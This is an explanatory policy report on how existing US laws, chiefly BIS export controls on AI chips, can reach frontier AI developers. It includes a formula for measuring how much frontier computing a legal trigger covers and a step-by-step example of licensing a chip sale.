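# Legal triggers for overseeing AI developers: what each one reaches and what it misses

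## What a legal trigger is and where AI developers can be reached

A legal trigger is a fact that brings a person or company under a law. For example, offering shares to the public brings a company under securities law, and sending a listed chip abroad brings the sender under export law. Without a trigger, an agency has no authority to ask questions or give orders. A company that trains an AI model in its own building in Texas, with its own money and on chips bought from an American seller, may never do anything that requires a federal license.

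Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their frontier activity is training these models, using them in-house, releasing and selling them, and running the computers needed for all of this. The European Union and some American states have passed statutes written for these developers, but as of December 2026 Congress has not. Most of the leading developers and chip designers are in the United States, where the federal government relies on powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as controlling trade in goods with military uses, buying things for the government and protecting investors.

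### Grounds for claiming authority

A legal trigger can work only if the state has a ground for making law about the person or thing it covers. International law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains, and lawyers recognise six traditional kinds of connection. The power to make a rule is separate from the power to enforce it, so an American agency may lawfully write a rule for a warehouse in Malaysia but have no right to send an inspector there.

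Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A data centre in Virginia is subject to American law whoever owns it, and so is the computing a foreign company does there.

A state can regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality. For example, an American engineer who takes a job at a chip plant in China needs a US government licence if the work would help produce certain advanced chips. The requirement covers any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist that production, according to Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation.

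A third ground for jurisdiction is that conduct abroad has effects at home, and competition law is the usual example. If two Asian manufacturers fixed the price of the memory chips that go into American AI servers, US antitrust law would apply to them even though they made the agreement and the chips abroad.

Control can also follow an item. If a server full of American-designed chips is shipped from California to Singapore and its owner later wants to sell it to a buyer in Shanghai, that second sale, a re-export, may need an American licence even though no American takes part in it. The United States also claims authority over some goods that were never in the country, because a foreign factory made them with American software or equipment (the "foreign direct product" rule). None of the six traditional grounds fits these claims well. The nearest is the protective principle, which covers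 foreign conduct directed against a state's security, but its classic cases are espionage and counterfeiting, and a chip sale between two Asian companies is not much like either. In practice the claims work because manufacturers and resellers want to keep buying from American suppliers.

Unless Congress has clearly indicated that a statute applies abroad, American courts presume that it does not, and since a 5–4 Supreme Court decision in 2023 they have required the relevant conduct itself to take place in the United States. The main federal provision against securities fraud depends on where the trade happens, as the Transnational Litigation Blog notes. It would cover a Chinese developer that misled investors who bought its shares in New York, but not a San Francisco developer that misled investors who bought in Hong Kong. California's securities fraud statute covers fraud committed in California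 wherever the trade takes place.

Several states can have authority over the same company, and international law has no rule for ranking their claims. Google DeepMind, for example, is headquartered in London and has an American parent company, so both the UK and the US may regulate it.

### The bureau that runs export controls

Most of the item-based triggers belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods, software and technology with security uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its current powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

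The core of the rulebook is a list of more than 3,000 items that nobody may export to some or all countries without a licence. "Export" includes showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rules generally don't cover information that anyone may freely obtain and pass on. This exemption matters a great deal for open weights, the published numerical parameters of a model.

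Besides the list, BIS names foreign companies that may not receive goods without a licence, and it imposes end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without a public rulemaking. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which received such an "is informed" letter on August 26, 2022, covering certain chips bound for China and Russia.

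### From chip to customer

An AI model depends on a long chain of companies, most of which never train a model. The table follows the chain from chip design to the finished model's user and lists the fact at each link that can make a law apply.

| Link | Examples | Fact that can act as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Exporting a listed chip; sharing controlled design technology with a foreign national |
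| Foundry and packaging firm | TSMC in Taiwan | Shipping an advanced chip made with American technology |
| Server maker | Dell, Supermicro | Exporting a computer that contains listed chips |
| Data centre | SpaceX's Colossus sites | Reselling or moving chips abroad; holding chips somewhere other than the declared site |
| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Renting computing power to certain foreign customers |
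| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Selling shares; signing a government contract; meeting a size threshold in a law written for AI |
| Model | Weights held on a company's servers | Sending unpublished weights abroad, where BIS controls them |
| Customer | A federal agency; a foreign army | Buying on government terms; putting a product to a forbidden use |

Triggers near the top of the chain have the advantage of covering few companies and physical goods. The chain is narrowest at the foundry, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips for rival designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The firm can rebut the presumption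 with a datasheet from a designer that BIS recognises. It can also do so by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that the chip was packaged outside China and other embargoed countries or at an approved firm. Nvidia's H100, widely used for AI training since 2022, has 80 billion transistors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls computers that contain listed chips as well as the chips themselves, so its rules also reach server makers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) applied the same presumption of refusal to a company in Malaysia or Ireland whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China as to a buyer in China. The countries treated this way form Country Group D:5, the Export Administration Regulations' list of places under a US arms embargo.

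All these rules bind the sellers of hardware. An American developer that buys or rents chips at home exports nothing, so even the strictest chip export control would not let BIS regulate how that developer trains or tests a model. Triggers further down the supply chain apply to the developer directly, but the product there is a file, which can cross a border in minutes and which the developer can copy without limit.

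### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Since 2023 BIS has decided which chips count mainly by a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second at its theoretical peak. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the figure on a datasheet usually already includes it. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number multiplied. A chip typically handles twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives a similar result at either length. In BIS's example, a chip meets a threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per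 second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

*H100*, the University of Tübingen's specification sheet for its computing cluster, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the most powerful version of the H100 chip. That number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without it, which is half as high. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The 8-bit figures give the same result. The version on a plug-in card comes to about 12,100.

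Forgetting to remove sparsity would double the H100's result to about 31,700, wrongly putting it above a legal threshold of 21,000. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and stay within a cap on memory speed.

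TPP measures a single chip, not how many chips a buyer has or what they are doing, and a buyer could in principle make up for weak chips by using more of them. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres. A small chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the same control as a large one if its density is 5.92 or more.

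### Who the frontier developers are, and whose computers they use

In December 2026 the strongest models on sale come from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, and from Google, based in Mountain View with its main AI laboratory run from London. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, also counts two other American companies among the frontier laboratories, Meta in Menlo Park and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX in Texas. The best-known challengers outside the United States are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Europe's best-known challenger is Mistral AI in Paris. The Chinese companies are hard for American regulators to reach because neither territory nor nationality covers work they do in China on computers they own there. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on controlling chips and foreign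 sales of computing power.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended almost entirely on the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google owns its computing and held more than any other company at that date, mainly in chips it designed itself. Meta owns a large stock of chips and rents additional computing. Among companies that work only on AI, xAI used to be the exception. It owned most of the computing it used before SpaceX bought it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

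Ownership has since become more complicated, and a developer may now rent computing power from a direct competitor. SpaceX has rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), and by November it was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). An agency could use these arrangements to oversee developers, because a data centre's owner knows who its tenants are and roughly how much computing they use. But the American proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers have dealt with foreign customers, so they would not have required a report on OpenAI or Anthropic.

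### Why governments borrow older laws

Using an existing law saves time because the agency already has staff, forms and penalties, and it can sometimes skip the usual notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad chip controls in October 2022 without a prior public proposal. When companies complained, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it meant to withhold. A bill in Congress gives at least that much warning. But each existing law applies to the situations its drafters had in mind, so a company can avoid the law by avoiding those situations.

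The 2024 survey by Bullock and colleagues is the fullest attempt to see how far such powers stretch. It tested whether each power could support a system in which the government would track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their spread. The survey concluded that a complete system would almost certainly need new legislation. It also ranked the powers by likely usefulness, as judged in July 2024.

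The Defense Production Act ranked first. The Commerce Department was then using this Korean War statute to collect safety-test results from developers. Export controls ranked second, and the authors thought their further use was likely. They also thought that BIS could in theory extend licensing from chips to models, though they saw the constitutional protection of free speech as the main legal obstacle.

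Emergency powers came third, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets a President who declares an emergency of largely foreign origin regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreigners. A President might, for instance, require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The survey paired the act with a 1934 communications law that might let a President shut down data centres, and described its use as unlikely.

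The authors ranked conditions on federal money fourth and thought some use of them reasonably likely. A standard clause in government contracts could forbid the release of an unreviewed model, although a developer could avoid the clause by giving up government business. To narrow that gap, they suggested barring contractors from dealing with companies that refuse the conditions, a step they called novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

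The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was fifth. It can compel companies to hand over confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and in some data-security settlements it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. The authors still doubted it would take on licensing.

The survey placed foreign-investment review below these, followed by the nuclear secrecy law, copyright, antitrust, the statutes against biological and chemical weapons and, last, the controls on dangerous pathogens. Foreign-investment review works as a kind of licence, but only when there is a foreign investor. The survey included antitrust because the government could promise not to enforce it, which would let rival laboratories agree on safety standards or a joint pause.

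Part of the ranking is out of date. The survey marked three powers as already in use, two of them (the Defense Production Act and the emergency powers) because of Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The third, export controls, was based on separate regulations and stayed in use after the order was revoked.

The survey does not mention securities law, which licenses nothing. In 2024, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially to do so on June 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

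## How to measure how much frontier activity a trigger captures

A trigger's coverage is the share of frontier activity that it legally reaches and that the authority can in practice see and act on. An authority may find a power easy to use and still miss most of the companies that matter. The 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI ranked legal powers by their likely usefulness but did not estimate how much of the industry each one would reach. To estimate coverage, an analyst chooses what to count, adds up what the trigger catches, and sorts the rest by why the authority misses it.

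### Choosing what to count

An analyst can count developers, models trained, computing capacity or stages of activity (training, internal use and release), and the choice can completely change the answer. For example, a rule requiring every American developer to report the final training run of each new model would cover 100% of the leading American developers and 100% of their new models.

The rule covers a much smaller share of computing. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and running its models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, the rule would cover less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing. By stage, the rule covers only training, so a developer could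 use a finished model in-house for months without reporting anything more.

The right measure depends on the risk in question. Counting models suits a concern about the release of a dangerous model, but it would miss a company quietly using a strong model to speed up its own research, which requires information about internal use. Computing power is the most common measure, mainly because public estimates of it allow comparisons between companies.

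### The formula

Coverage = the sum, over all actors, of (share of activity) × (1 if the trigger legally applies, otherwise 0) × (fraction the authority can see and act on)

Suppose one developer does 60% of all frontier activity and another does 40%. If a rule applies only to the larger one, and the agency can see half of what that company does, coverage is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5, or 30%. If a rule applies to only part of what a company does, the analyst splits the company into two actors. Meta, for example, would need one line for the chips it owns and another for those it rents.

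The second factor comes from reading the law, and its value often depends on whether a rule follows a company's headquarters or the place where the work happens. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold positions in it. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland have nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its soil. A Swiss rule based on territory would therefore miss most of the positions that Swiss companies hold.

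The third factor is the hardest to estimate because people who hide an activity try to leave no records. Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips smugglers had brought into China in two ways, using evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of sellers offering them inside China. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges did overlap substantially. The combined range was still wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips' worth of computing through 2025. American export law applied to the controlled chips among them, so the second factor for those chips is 1, but the third is close to 0.

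### Six kinds of gap

The gap is whatever the formula leaves out. Gaps have different causes and need different remedies, so it helps to sort them. The examples in the table all use one imaginary rule that requires American cloud companies to report any customer renting more than 10,000 top-end chips.

| Kind of gap | Example | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the rule by design | Google trains a model on chips it owns, so there is no rental to report | A wider rule |
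| Below the threshold | A customer rents 9,000 chips | A lower threshold, or one that adds up related accounts |
| Moved abroad | A customer switches to a Malaysian cloud company | Agreements with other governments, or conditions on the chips |
| Replaced by something uncontrolled | A customer downloads an open-weight model instead of training one | A control on the substitute, if one is possible |
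| Hidden | A customer rents through five shell companies | Identity checks, inspections, informants |
| Covered but not enforced | The cloud company files its report and the agency has no one to read it | Staff, money, penalties |

In the last two rows, the rule applies but the authority can't see the activity or act on it, which lowers the third factor. In the other four rows, the second factor is 0. Some activity fits two rows, such as when a customer moves to Malaysia and hides its ownership. The analyst should count it once, under the gap the authority would have to close first (here, relocation), so that the percentages add up to 100.

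A gap that the drafters left on purpose exists from the rule's first day, and they can measure it in advance. Gaps from relocation and substitution tend to start small and grow as companies adapt to the rule, so an estimate made before the rule takes effect will usually overstate how much activity the trigger captures.

### Who owns the world's AI computing, and who uses it

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts a chip to H100e by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

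Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need weeks or months to install chips, so fewer were running. Epoch AI's main scenario assumes a three-month delay and gives 16 million, while a six-month delay gives 12 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million.

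Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. These figures do not show who was using the chips, because Epoch AI credits rented computing to the cloud company that owns it. They also leave out smuggled chips.

Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately, for the five American developers with the most computing. Together they used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if that was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that rent nearly all their computing, used 2.9 million of this, so almost half of the five developers' computing was rented, even before counting what Meta rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes the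 Google chips that Anthropic rents in Anthropic's total, not Google DeepMind's, to avoid double counting. The figures leave out the computers that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might add about 25% to each developer's total.

The split by country depends just as much on method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, relying mostly on customs records, estimates that about 72% of the AI computing capacity made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts China's share at 18% when counting chips regardless of speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11% by measuring electrical power. In May 2025, Epoch AI had estimated 15% by adding up known computing clusters.

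None of these figures shows which country's developers use the machines. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, customers can use many of the largest systems remotely, so a company in Shanghai may be using a data centre in Virginia.

### A worked example: foreign customers of American clouds

A rule could require American cloud companies to identify and report their foreign customers, wherever the data centre is, roughly as American proposals have suggested. To measure how much frontier activity this rule would capture, an analyst needs data on the computing that the main frontier developers use, including the Chinese ones.

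Epoch AI gives estimates with ranges for the five American developers. Its smuggling study implies that computers inside China totaled about 2 million H100e, since its central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was roughly a third of what China had. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' rented computing abroad at about 1 million H100e in 2026. That figure covers foreign clouds in general, so the example assumes that American companies supply half of it and that the agency could identify and act on 70% of those companies' Chinese customers. Both numbers are guesses.

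| Actor | Computing, million H100e (range) | Share | Rule applies | Seen and acted on | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 19% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 17% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 13% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 11% | 0 | – | 0 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 7% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Chinese companies, computers in China | 2.0 (1.6–2.9) | 22% | 0 | – | 0 |
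| Chinese companies, American clouds | 0.5 (0.25–0.75) | 5.5% | 1 | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 3.8% |
| Chinese companies, other foreign clouds | 0.5 (0.25–0.75) | 5.5% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 9.1 | 100% | | | about 4% |

Coverage is about 4%. It falls to 1% with every input at the end of its range that lowers the result, and rises to 10% with every input at the other end. Even if every foreign cloud were American and the agency missed nothing, coverage would be only 11%, so better data on those two guesses would not show the rule to be broad.

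Most of the gap is by design. The five American developers account for 67% of the total, and computers in China, which no cloud company rents out from America, account for another 22%. The 5.5% on other foreign clouds is harder to classify, because it counts as moved abroad if the customer left an American cloud to avoid the rule, but as outside by design if the customer never used one. The remaining 1.6% is hidden or not enforced. The rule has no threshold, so no activity is missed for falling below one.

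Several weaknesses in the data push the 4% up or down:

- The dates do not match. The American figures are for December 2025 and the rented Chinese computing is for 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing during 2026. If the five American developers merely doubled theirs, coverage would fall to about 2%.
- The Chinese figures include all uses of AI chips, such as choosing which videos to show people, while the American ones try to include only frontier work. If half of the Chinese computing does other things, coverage is again about 2%.
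- European developers such as Mistral are missing, because Epoch AI's data on users covers only American companies so far. Every 100,000 H100e that a European developer rents from an American cloud would add up to one percentage point.

How a rule defines "foreign customer" could matter more than any of these. Google DeepMind has a 0 in the table because it mostly uses its parent company's computers. But a rule that counted foreign affiliates as foreign customers might cover DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. If the rule covered all of DeepMind's computing, coverage would rise by up to 17 points.

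The drafters could also drop the word "foreign". The rule would then cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which add up to 32 points, for a total of about 36%. The right denominator also depends on the rule's purpose. If a government only wants to watch Chinese developers, it is the 3 million H100e that Chinese companies use, and the original rule covers about 12% of that.

### Why computing is an imperfect measure of capability

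Computing power helps to identify the frontier. The companies with the strongest models are among those with the most chips. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan described Chinese laboratories as short of chips and several months or more behind. But the relationship is loose. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, yet its leading developers are only six to nine months ahead, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A rule that covered all five American developers and no one else would score 67% in the table above. Within a year, a developer outside the rule would probably have a model as strong as those the government had been watching.

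Some laws written for AI developers cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. The models below that line become more capable each year, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, for example by cleaning the training data. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A model with fewer parameters generally needs less computing to run and often less to train. Developers at the frontier mostly stay above the line because they use the computing they save to train stronger models.

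Developers can also add computing after training, when a model is in use. Running models for users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. A model that works for an hour can solve problems it would get wrong in a minute, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. An agency that measured only training runs would therefore underestimate what someone with many chips could do with a modestly trained model.

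A developer can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The copier pays for far less computing than the original developer did, and its purchases may look like those of ordinary customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said the companies had also become more efficient.

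If copying explains most of Chinese companies' progress, American developers could slow the copying by checking who opens accounts, and the government could require those checks. If efficiency explains most of it, Chinese companies will keep much of their progress whatever American developers do with their accounts. In both cases, the share of computing a rule covers overstates how much control the rule gives over who has capable models.

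A second count partly corrects for this. The analyst lists every developer whose best model is within about a year of the strongest and marks which ones the trigger applies to. The rule on foreign cloud customers would still miss every American developer, but it would do better on this count than its 4% suggests, because it would apply to any Chinese developer near the frontier that rents even a small part of its computing from an American company.

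## Export licences for AI chips

Whether a seller of AI chips needs an American licence depends on what the chip is, whether American law applies to it, where it is going and who is buying it. BIS changed its rules on destinations and buyers several times between January 2025 and November 2026, and for part of that period exporters had to ask which rules it was enforcing.

### How a chip gets onto the control list

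BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, and the one for AI chips is 3A090. Entry 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, which have a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. Entry 3A090.b covers a middle band of chips, which have a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Entry 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A separate number, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain listed chips. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are listed only if their TPP reaches 4,800.

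The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew these lines in October 2023. It presented them as a way to close loopholes in the previous year's controls, according to the trade-law summary *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip for China. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses both parts of 3A090.b. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that BIS had imposed a licence requirement on the chip anyway, by letter. Companies can design products around a published threshold, and a letter lets BIS respond without rewriting the threshold.

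### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, and companies often build them into servers in Asia, so many of these chips never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to them. It applies when a foreign company makes a chip directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with American technology. Leading chip factories all depend on such equipment, so almost every advanced AI chip meets the second condition.

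BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Taiwanese server maker therefore has to check American licensing rules even when it sells to a buyer in Japan. The rule only brings the chip under American law, and whether the sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

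### One sale, step by step

Suppose in December 2026 a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell 125 servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company has Singaporean directors and a Singaporean bank account, but a company in Hangzhou owns it through a holding company.

1. The seller classifies the goods. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800 and it falls under 3A090.a. The servers fall under 4A090.
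2. The seller checks whether American law applies. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and they will go straight to Singapore, but the foreign direct product rule covers them.
3. The seller looks at the destination. BIS has required a licence for advanced chips bound for Singapore since November 19, 2026. Before that date, this step would not have stopped the sale.
4. The seller traces the buyer's ownership. The buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the sale needs a licence wherever outside the United States the chips are going. This duty dates from November 17, 2023.
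5. The seller asks what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS restricts sales for military use and, since November 2026, sales to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.
6. The seller applies, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal because the buyer is a Chinese-owned company outside China.

Export licensing rules treat the same 1,000 chips differently depending on the buyer. In the table, we assume that none of the buyers serves Chinese customers or the military.

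| Buyer | Licence needed in December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Texas | No | BIS requires no licence for chips sent to the United States |
| Chinese-owned company in Texas | No | The parent rule applies only outside the United States |
| German company in Germany | No | BIS requires no licence for that destination |
| Approved company in the United Arab Emirates | No | BIS ended the requirement in July 2026 |
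| American-owned company in Singapore | No, if the seller reports the sale | Exemption for companies with an American parent |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes | Destination |
| Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Yes, with refusal presumed | Destination and parent |
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes, with refusal presumed | Destination and parent; BIS reviews H200 sales to China case by case only if the chips leave from the United States |

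The parent rule depends on where a group has its headquarters, so a Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters and holding company to Japan would probably fall outside it. If the start-up moved to Singapore instead, it would now need a licence anyway because of the destination.

### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It replaced a list of restricted destinations with a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions for trusted countries and for companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, though BIS left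 the text in its regulations for another 18 months.

That text created confusion about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 2023, BIS had put the parent rule for both 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips in its own section. The Diffusion Rule moved the part about 3A090.a chips, the strongest ones, into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce that requirement, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the parent rule for those chips still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence for a weaker 3A090.b chip but not for an H200.

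BIS rejected this reading on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said its promise not to enforce had never covered buyers with a Chinese parent, because the licence requirement for them predated the Diffusion Rule. The law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) still describes the point as an ambiguity created by the rollback.

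If BIS is right, anyone who sold such chips to a Chinese subsidiary abroad without a licence broke the law. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's later statements about the legality of earlier data centres serving Chinese companies "contestable", so a court might have to settle the matter.

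BIS's guidance gives no figure for how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought. The closest public estimate, about 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, includes both chips owned by their own subsidiaries and chips owned by unrelated cloud companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed, which he describes as a Chinese company, and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. At $30,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy at most 400,000 chips, and fewer if the price includes servers.

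A similar gap remains for the foreign companies that BIS lists by name, because restrictions on a listed company don't automatically cover its subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. The parent rule closes this gap for chips under 3A090 when the listed company is Chinese, but an unlisted subsidiary can often still buy weaker chips.

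### H200s for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. The two limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to meet these limits, as it designed the H20 to meet earlier ones.

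An exporter has to certify several things to get case-by-case review:

- The computing power of all units of that chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received since the chip went on sale.
- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment on American soil.
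- The chips are not for military use, and the buyer will keep military and other prohibited users from reaching them over a network.
- If the buyer rents the chips out, it will not hand model weights trained on them to anyone missing from the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

The condition on weights is unusual because it uses a chip licence to restrict what happens to a model after training. An American laboratory can measure a chip before export, but BIS would have trouble checking compliance with this condition because it cannot inspect a customer list in Shanghai without China's consent.

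The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes refusal if the chips come from a third country or if the buyer is a Chinese subsidiary abroad. A company in Beijing might therefore get a licence for a data centre in China but be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia, where an American ally or partner might find them easier to inspect.

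The volume cap allows many chips because Nvidia sold so many H200s in earlier years. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap would permit between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. One million H200s would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make for itself in 2026. They would also add about half to China's stock of computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's figures imply was roughly 2 million H100 equivalents.

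The cap is unlikely to grow much. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers had moved to newer chips.

The condition on American supply could limit sales more than the cap does. IFP found weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would take chips from American buyers, but strong evidence that making new ones would. The H200 and newer chips need the same memory and factory capacity, which had sold out for 2026. IFP calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. By that reasoning, an exporter could honestly certify sales from stock but not from new production. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot expand supply, so it would be less reliable if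 new memory plants opened.

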